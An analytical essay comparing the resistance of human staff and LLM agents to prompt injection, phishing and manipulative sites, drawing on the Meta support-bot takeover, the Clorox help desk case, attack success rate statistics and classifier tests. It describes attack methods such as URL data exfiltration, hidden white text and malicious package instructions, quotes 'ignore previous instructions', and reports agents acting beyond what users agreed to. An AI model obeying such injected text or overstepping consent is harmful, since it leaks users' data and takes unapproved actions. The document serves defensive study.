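Asking what safeguards a person would need can miss those that only a model needs. A clerk is unlikely to add a customer's postcode to the end of a web address, where the site's owner could read it, but an attacker can get a model to do so while it loads an image in the background. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check against this called Safe Url. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public web addresses. An agent can open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try something else or asks the user first.

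OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites too weak, because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere. A very strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The check is meant to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of information can still get out. OpenAI arrived at this safeguard by analysing sources and sinks, a method it uses alongside the comparison with staff.

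### Two help desks

Meta's support bot and the help desk that Cognizant, an IT contractor, ran for Clorox could both restore access for people who were locked out. Attackers reportedly got in through each of them by asking for access.

According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, a video of the Instagram attack shows someone typing "Just link my new email address", followed by a username, the new address and a promise to send the code. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the bot then sent the new address a one-time code that allowed a password reset. Receiving the code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the address he had just supplied, not that he owned the account.

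Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames the missing address check in separate code, not the tool. If that is right, the process failed, and a more cautious bot would have been only a second line of defence. Willison (2026) does not blame the model's judgement either. He thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole account recovery process.

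Other parts of the process matter too. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video on Telegram said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a texted code. Meta also says that the potential victims were limited to accounts without it. Monitoring was poor. Meta took about six weeks to discover the breach, according to the filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It disabled the tool the day it found the problem.

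The human example comes from a lawsuit by Clorox, and a court has yet to decide whether the company's account is true. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations. Clorox says that under procedures it updated in January 2023, help desk workers had to send callers to a verification tool called MyID or, if the tool was unavailable, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. On August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee allegedly obtained new passwords without passing either check. He then said that his multi-factor login wasn't working, and the agent allegedly reset that too.

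Clorox says he called again the same day for further resets and had the employee's login codes sent to a different phone number. It alleges that he then used the same method to take over the account of someone in IT security, and that the agent never sent the emails that should have alerted the first employee and his manager. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million.

Cognizant denies responsibility. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and it calls Clorox's own security system "inept". Maxie Reynolds, a security expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), says a fair judgement needs the full transcripts. If the caller only had to ask, she would call it negligence rather than social engineering.

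In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The law firm Hunton says in its note on the ruling, *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, that the court treated password resets as a critical security function rather than low-level administration. The judge did not decide whether Clorox's remaining claims are true.

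If the allegations are accurate, the workers failed by ignoring a rule, but the process failed too. The software apparently let an agent reset a password without any record that MyID had verified the caller, so the rule depended on the agent remembering to follow it. The fallback was also weak, since a manager's name is hardly a secret. A call-back would have been better, but only to the number on file before that day's changes, because once the caller had changed the number, the call could have reached him.

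Both cases suggest that a reset should wait until code has confirmed the requester's identity, whether a person or a model handles the request. We can't tell from them whether people or models are easier to fool, because nobody has published how many fraudulent requests either desk refused.

### What people have that models may lack

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues in detail against treating models like staff. Schneier imagines a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, which Schneier attributes to several layers of defence. Instinct makes people careful about actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. Social norms help them decide whom to trust, partly because they remember who has cheated them. Employers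 add procedures, approvals and a manager to ask.

People also consider what they see and hear, who is asking, and what their job allows. When something feels wrong, they tend to stop and reconsider, which Schneier calls an interruption reflex. He argues that a model reduces this context to similarities between pieces of text. Training also makes the model inclined to please users and to answer when it should say that it doesn't know. A worker unsure about the cash drawer would ask her boss, but the model would decide without asking. Schneier concludes that current models are "far more gullible than people".

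The essay supports this with examples and doesn't compare how often people and models fall for the same attack. Some of the examples, such as models obeying "ignore previous instructions", don't describe the strongest recent models well. Willison reports that Anthropic staff, citing an experiment on paid testers, claim that the automatic checks in their coding agent carry less risk than the average human reviewer.

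Schneier accepts that people are often fooled. He describes a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. If Clorox's account is right, the interruption reflex also failed when a caller claimed that their password and second proof of identity had both stopped working. Human defences probably depend heavily on the setting. The shop's clerk can't see or hear the people who email her, has never met most of them and knows that her employer wants quick replies. She therefore relies largely on procedure, which the shop can put into code.

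But code covers only the dangers that someone foresaw. Suppose a man asks which days a customer is usually home to receive parcels. The question doesn't involve a refund or address change, so no rule stops the model from answering, but the clerk might find it creepy and refuse. Schneier advises training a drive-through's model narrowly on ordering food and having it pass everything else to a manager. The shop could do the same, but the clerk would have more work.

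### Does the cause of the mistake matter?

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison for a different reason. It responds to OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas, which likened prompt injection to scams and hoped that users would come to trust the agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The Decoder objects that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in the architecture of language models. Companies can train people to spot scams, but OpenAI is responsible for fixing the model. The Decoder thinks that equating the two shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

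A clerk and an LLM assistant make mistakes for different reasons, but a customer who loses $400 in store credit loses the same amount either way. The cause matters more to the owner, who has to prevent the next loss. The owner can explain a mistake to the clerk, and can change the assistant's instructions or add a check in code, but only the supplier can retrain the model. The clerk's past performance is also a better guide to the future, because she will probably be much the same next year, while the assistant's supplier may replace the model before then.

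But the contrast is less sharp than The Decoder suggests. OpenAI does train its models on attacks, and instructing people doesn't make them reliable. Clorox says its service desk manager met the managers of Cognizant's team every week to discuss the rules.

The complaint about responsibility is more justified against the December post than the March one. OpenAI asked users in December to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, but in March it made designers responsible for limiting the harm a misled agent can do. The shop's customers didn't choose the assistant and can't supervise it, so the shop should answer for the assistant's mistakes as it would for the clerk's.

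### What makes the comparison fair

Suppose 4% of fraudulent emails mislead the clerk and 2% mislead the assistant. The lower rate is little evidence that the assistant is more secure unless both had the same task and authority, and faced the same attackers and number of attempts.

If the shop's assistant handles the easy claims and passes the difficult ones to the clerk, her error rate will rise even though she is as careful as before. Both should therefore answer the same mix of emails, without knowing which are tests. The mix should include honest requests, because otherwise a worker who refused everyone would get a perfect score.

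In Meta's case, the old support system may also have offered a different service from the bot. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security says recovering an Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system, and 404 Media reports complaints from users who couldn't reach a person. The bot was meant to be much faster. A fair comparison has to include the honest owners the bot helped, the thieves it let in, and the time a slow queue gives an owner to notice an attack.

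Mistakes can cost more when the worker has more authority. The clerk can approve refunds above $50 and move any account, so she could be misled half as often as the assistant and still lose more money. The owner could give both the same limits for the test, or multiply each error rate by the cost of a typical error. Otherwise, the owner may attribute savings to the assistant's judgement when they come from the refund cap.

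Testers should have the same skill, time and money for attacking the assistant and the clerk, but be free to choose different attacks to suit each. White text on a white background can mislead the assistant, but the clerk will never see it. A long, sympathetic correspondence might work better on her.

An assistant that is fooled less often per attempt than the clerk can still be fooled more often in total if it allows more attempts. If a fraudster has a 4% chance of success with each email to the clerk, who stops answering after three, he averages 0.12 successes. If he has a 2% chance with each email to the assistant, which answers 200, he averages four. The shop can narrow this gap with code that sends an account to the clerk after three refused requests. The code counts requests by account because a fraudster can use many mailboxes. He can still practise on accounts he opens himself.

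## What a measured attack success rate says about a determined attacker

A fraudster with a 2% chance per email averages four successes in 200 emails, but he needs only one to take over an account. Suppliers often publish the success rate for a single attempt, so the owner has to work out the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

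P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each email has a 2% chance of fooling the model, 200 emails give the fraudster a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2% per email, they give him a 33% chance, and he needs about 350 emails for an even chance. So when a model is ten times harder to fool, he has to send about ten times as many emails, which cost almost nothing to send. This arithmetic is behind Willison's view that 99% is a failing grade.

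### Why the formula predicts too much

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, gives figures for checking the formula. They come from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several developers, AISI and AISI's American counterpart. Participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where success would cause irreversible harm, such as stolen data or an unauthorised payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked well across several models.

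Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The formula predicts 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

The likely reason is that the formula treats every scenario as equally hard. Suppose attacks always fail in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeed 5.6% of the time in the last. The average is still 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has a 58% chance of at least one success in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, which averages 2.1%. Repeat successes in the weak scenario raise the rate per attempt but don't break any other scenario. Other mixes of easy and hard scenarios would also fit the published figures, and all of them give a lower figure than the formula.

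Anthropic also ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The gap is much larger there:

| Test, without added safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
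| Opus 5 writing code, Shade | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5 operating a screen, Shade | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran on its public endpoint, which may have included safeguards.

The last two rows have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the share of scenarios the attacker broke is more than four times as high in the coding row. Which column matters to the shop depends on the sink. A thousand attempts at 0.5% yield five successes on average, however unevenly they are spread across scenarios, so the rate per attempt is enough to estimate losses from $50 refunds. For account takeover, where one success can give the fraudster wording to reuse, the owner needs the share of scenarios that break.

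Even that share is an average over other people's systems, and the owner has only one assistant. In the screen-control scenario that broke, about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. A low average may therefore mean that most assistants are safe and a few are easy to break, and the owner can't tell from the average which kind she has.

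### The spread between models

The choice of model makes a large difference. Besides Anthropic's card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a larger Gray Swan set, of 1,810 attacks. Gray Swan also publishes its own Frontier Hazard Tracker, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe. All three give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds:

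| Model | Developer | Attack set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 attacks | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 attacks | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 attacks | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 1,130 attacks | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,130 attacks | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 1,130 attacks | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% |
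| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 attacks | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Tracker | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Tracker | 94.3% |

Comparisons between attack sets are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on another, so Astra's 8.5% doesn't show that it is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Test conditions also differed, since Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and competitors' models through their public services, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. But these differences are small compared with the range in the tracker, from 2.3% to 94.3%.

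Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

For many models, the owner will find no comparable figure. According to VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison of four developers' safety documents, only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. By publishing a 15-attempt figure for Astra, OpenAI has therefore improved what buyers can learn as well as the model itself.

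Attack success rates have fallen quickly, although changes in the tests make it hard to measure by how much. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with safeguards in its browser extension, compared with 8.0% without them. The attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

The 1.4% figure is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once. If every environment were equally hard, that attacker would succeed about 76% of the time. If all the successes came from a few environments where every attack worked, the attacker would succeed in only 1.4% of environments. Anthropic didn't publish the breakdown that would narrow this range, but it did write that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

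### What zero successes show

By the summer of 2026, some tests found no successful attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Auto mode is a set of safeguards for Anthropic's coding agent. It scans incoming text for injections, and a classifier trained to tell safe actions from dangerous ones checks what the agent is about to do.

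Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using software versions from July 2026, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent succeeded 5.83% of the time with a similar automatic check, and 19.03% of the time with full access and no check.

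No successes in n attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 720 independent attempts, the upper limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

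But ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If a scenario resists the first run, it will probably resist the other nine. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

| Similarity of runs (ρ) | Attempts' worth of evidence | Upper limit on the success rate |
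|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

We cannot estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so the cautious limit is about 4%. The same limit applies to the share of similar scenarios that would break within ten attempts.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so none was adapted to the models or safeguards being tested. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a researcher demonstrated a working attack outside this set in August 2026. That is compatible with the test results, because a sample of old attacks can't set a limit on how often new ones succeed.

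The test also left few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. With the safeguards off, the same attacks succeeded against the recent Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, equivalent to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The fall to zero could easily be luck.

Anthropic's browser test is better evidence that the safeguards work. It gave attackers ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Against Mythos 5, they succeeded in 71 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Against Opus 5, the number fell from 11 to none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on. By the rule of three, up to 2.3% of similar environments could still be compromised within ten attempts, so "solved" is too strong.

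In the email challenge that Willison reports, some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.05% if the emails are treated as independent and 0.15% if each person is counted once. Both limits are impressively low, but the challenge covered only one agent, with one configuration and one secret.

An attack success rate measured in one setting transfers poorly to others, even for the same model. VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.6 system card reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of the tests. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

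The email challenge is closer to the support assistant's work than the screen test is. But an agent has an obvious reason to refuse a stranger who asks for a secret, whereas customers have good reasons to ask for an address change. The challenge is evidence that crude emails will fail, but the shop can't use it to estimate how often a plausible request will succeed.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

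A fixed test applies a prepared list of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response to the results. The retry formula doesn't account for this learning because it assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Its prediction can therefore be too low for an adaptive attacker, although it is too high when some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

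*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. These were research defences, so 90% is not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed against a product sold in 2026. But the study shows that a defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list can still offer almost no resistance to someone who has studied that defence.

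US government testers found the same with a commercial model. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Safety Institute's tests of hijacking attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack included in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

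Repeating each attack 25 times, without changing it, raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the formula would give near certainty within 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. For this model, writing a better attack raised the success rate far more than repeating an old one, though the two experiments started from different rates.

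Large numbers of people can also adapt their attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Success rates per attempt ran from 0.5% to 8.5%, so if the attempts were spread evenly across the models, about 100 would have succeeded against even the most resistant one.

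A developer that tests with its own attacker may miss weaknesses that outsiders find. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to both test and train its models. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If 0.21% of injections succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most 3.1%. For Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside the company, that chance was 8.5%. The scenarios also differed, so training against GPT-Red may explain only part of the gap.

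Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a 2026 study that helps explain such gaps. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. The first produced 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks, although they don't claim this is the whole cause.

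PIPETTE rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques, then trains agents to check that each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against the resulting agents in under 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks.

The twentyfold difference can't be attributed to adaptation alone, because the adaptive attackers also had 250 attempts instead of one, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already broke them on an unprotected model. The 0.5% rate is also per attempt, while the 10% rate is the share of tasks broken within 250 attempts. If each of 250 independent attempts had a 0.5% chance, the attacker would succeed 71% of the time, so 10% on these hard tasks is arguably a good result for the defense. The sample is small, however, and four broken tasks out of 40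 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The adaptive attackers also ran on a model of only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers expect that attackers with more resources might do better.

The study also measured how many of the users' real tasks the agents finished. Under one attack, the Prompt Guard filter blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but its agent finished only 16% of the tasks, compared with 58% for PIPETTE's agent. The filter discards any document it flags, including the parts the user needs.

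Anthropic argues that adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger. Shade can tune its attacks on the test scenarios and make 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is reasonable for a company's internal agent but weaker for a support desk, where a fraudster can open an account and practise. The coding test may also understate what an attacker could do by working on Opus 5 directly, because Shade tuned its attacks on earlier models before trying them on Opus 5.

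### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The shop might test its assistant with 1,000 emails and then receive 100,000 in a year. A failure too rare to appear in the test could still happen several times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate such failures before they occur. It works in four steps:

1. For each test email, estimate the probability p that the model does the forbidden thing. This can be far below one in 1,000, because the tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to the forbidden words instead of waiting for it to produce them.
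2. Convert each p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the emails with the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of emails that score above s. The points near the top tend to lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line until the share is 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of n emails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 test emails has a one-in-a-million chance of moving an account, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In this case, each tenfold increase in emails reduces −ln p by a third:

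| Emails | Forbidden action on the worst email |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A test that counted only actual failures would almost certainly have found none, but the trend suggests a failure within the year. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts stayed accurate for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

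The method assumes that later emails come from the same mix as the test emails and that the line stays straight. The first assumption is reasonable for honest customers, whose odd phrasing might occasionally trigger the wrong action. It fails for a fraudster, who looks for the emails at the far end of the line and may write a kind of email that wasn't in the test. The shop also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

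Another approach is to extend the curve of success against the number of attempts. Older figures show how much depends on the assumed shape. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for that model after one, ten and 100 attempts. Suppose that an analyst had only the first two and wanted to predict the third:

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
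|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario is equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Difficulty varies smoothly (a beta distribution) | 4.7% | 33.6% | about 85% |
| 39% of scenarios never break, and the rest are equally hard | 4.7% | 33.6% | about 61% |
| Reported result | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The second and third assumptions fit the early data equally well, but their predictions differ by 24 points. The third prediction happens to be close to the measured rate, which suggests that some scenarios resisted every attack in that test. Nobody could have known this from the first ten attempts. The curve also doesn't show whether those scenarios would resist a better attacker, because it only covers more attempts of the kind the test already used.

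### A test that would separate the views

The flattening curves support treating security as managed risk. If attacks keep failing in many scenarios however often an attacker tries, a shop with a good model and a limit on attempts may face a small and fairly stable loss. But the results of adaptive attacks show that a stable rate can last only until somebody finds a new technique, which supports the case for guarantees. Attack rates can't show how a model compares with a clerk until people face the same attacks.

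The shop's owner, or more realistically the supplier of the support software, could test these competing predictions on the shop's assistant. They would prepare 300 variations of the address-change request and give a team of skilled attackers 1,000 attempts at each. The attackers would know all the defences and see every reply. A second team would then try different methods on the variations where the first team had failed. The emails would also include honest requests, as in a fair comparison with the clerk.

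If the first team's successes levelled off and the second team added few, there would be strong support for managed risk, at least until the supplier changed the model. If the second team broke many scenarios that had survived 1,000 attempts, the first team's rate would have been a poor guide to what any determined attacker could do. If the second team broke none of those scenarios, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it could break at 1%.

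The testers should run every test twice, first without requiring confirmation from the old address and then with it, and count the accounts that actually move. If the guarantee holds, no accounts will move in the second run, even for emails that fool the model every time. A single account moved without a confirmation would disprove it.

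## Whether people and models fail in the same way

Comparing the assistant with the clerk requires testing both people and models on the same deception, and few researchers have done so. The largest experiment of this kind concerns commands rather than emails, but it is still relevant to any design in which a model proposes and a person approves, such as the tool that drafts replies for the clerk to send.

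### A thousand testers and a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each risky command or, in auto mode, let a classifier decide. Anthropic published a comparison of the two in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. No dangerous command actually ran. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's totals also show how the answers overlapped:

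| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had been equally likely to refuse any command, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They refused six, so some commands probably looked harmless to both. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of missed commands would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. In practice, the gain might be even smaller because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. The study doesn't measure that effect, because the testers weren't reviewing the classifier's decisions.

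Testers showed approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read a request when it is rare and they can see what is at stake.

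The clerk who approves 200 drafts in a morning is like a tester late in a session. The owner would make better use of her attention by sending her only the few address changes and large refunds, plus a sample of the other drafts.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own projects might do better. The classifier also had favourable conditions, because the commands were plainly dangerous and nobody had written them to fool it. Anthropic sells the classifier, although an outside vendor ran the sessions. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for these sessions, which a fair comparison would need.

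Willison accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about deliberate attacks. For example, a software package might come with instructions to fetch files before running its tests, using a second package that steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch that.

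### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, 6.3% is far from the rate for all sessions. The gap is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

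The classifier did worse in an earlier test. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

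Anthropic chose some of the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action. Since people had already caught those cases, readers can't use the set to estimate how many such cases people usually catch. Anthropic concedes that a user who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier, which it calls "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

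In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant and would probably spot the mistake if she looked, but the testers' falling refusal rate suggests that people often don't look. Asking the account's owner to confirm an address change therefore makes sense, because she knows whether she requested it and will rarely be asked to confirm one.

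### Manipulative websites

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) tested people and agents on dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid protection plan. They added such designs to 55 real shopping and travel sites, then gave 29 people and five agents ordinary tasks, such as ordering a pizza. Twenty-five of the people believed that the designs belonged to the sites.

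The people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The results by type of design vary much more:

| Design | Avoided by people | Avoided by the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| A fee or other detail hidden until the user clicks | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| An option selected in advance | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Confusing wording, such as a double negative | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
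| An advertisement that looks like a working button | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Wording that makes the user feel guilty | 85.3% | 82.9–97.1% |
| A pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |

Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and any agent, either overall or on any single design. But with only about 30 to 45 trials per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. For example, people did better than all five agents on options selected in advance, and a larger study might confirm that.

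Agents and people also seem to make similar numbers of mistakes for different reasons. Three of the agents read the page's code as well as a screenshot. They easily found the tiny button that closes a pop-up, but two of them often clicked on disguised advertisements, perhaps because the code for the ad's button didn't include the word "Advertisement" printed above it. The two agents that saw only screenshots had the opposite pattern. Several people said they dismissed such things by reflex without reading them, which works for a pop-up but not for text with a double negative.

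The study's participants were mostly young, well-educated people who shopped online every week, and its agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the shop's clerk or a current assistant. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on four purpose-built sites. They didn't test people on those sites, so their result can't show whether a person would have done better.

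### Phishing employees

Researchers know far more about how employees respond to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access. UC San Diego Health, a large American health system, sent its staff one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email.

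The failure rate depended on the email. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. In the first month, 9.7% of employees failed. By the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once.

The retry formula from the previous section works fairly well here. The average email fooled 12.7% of its recipients, and each employee received about 7.5 emails. If everyone were equally likely to click and each email were independent, about 64% would have clicked at least once. Only 56% did, because some people click repeatedly. The gap is much larger in the automated attacks on Opus 5 writing code, where the attacker broke only about half as many scenarios as the formula predicted. The comparison is loose, since the employees received a different email each month. Still, few employees seem able to resist every email,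 whereas a model may resist hundreds of attempts in one scenario and fail easily in another.

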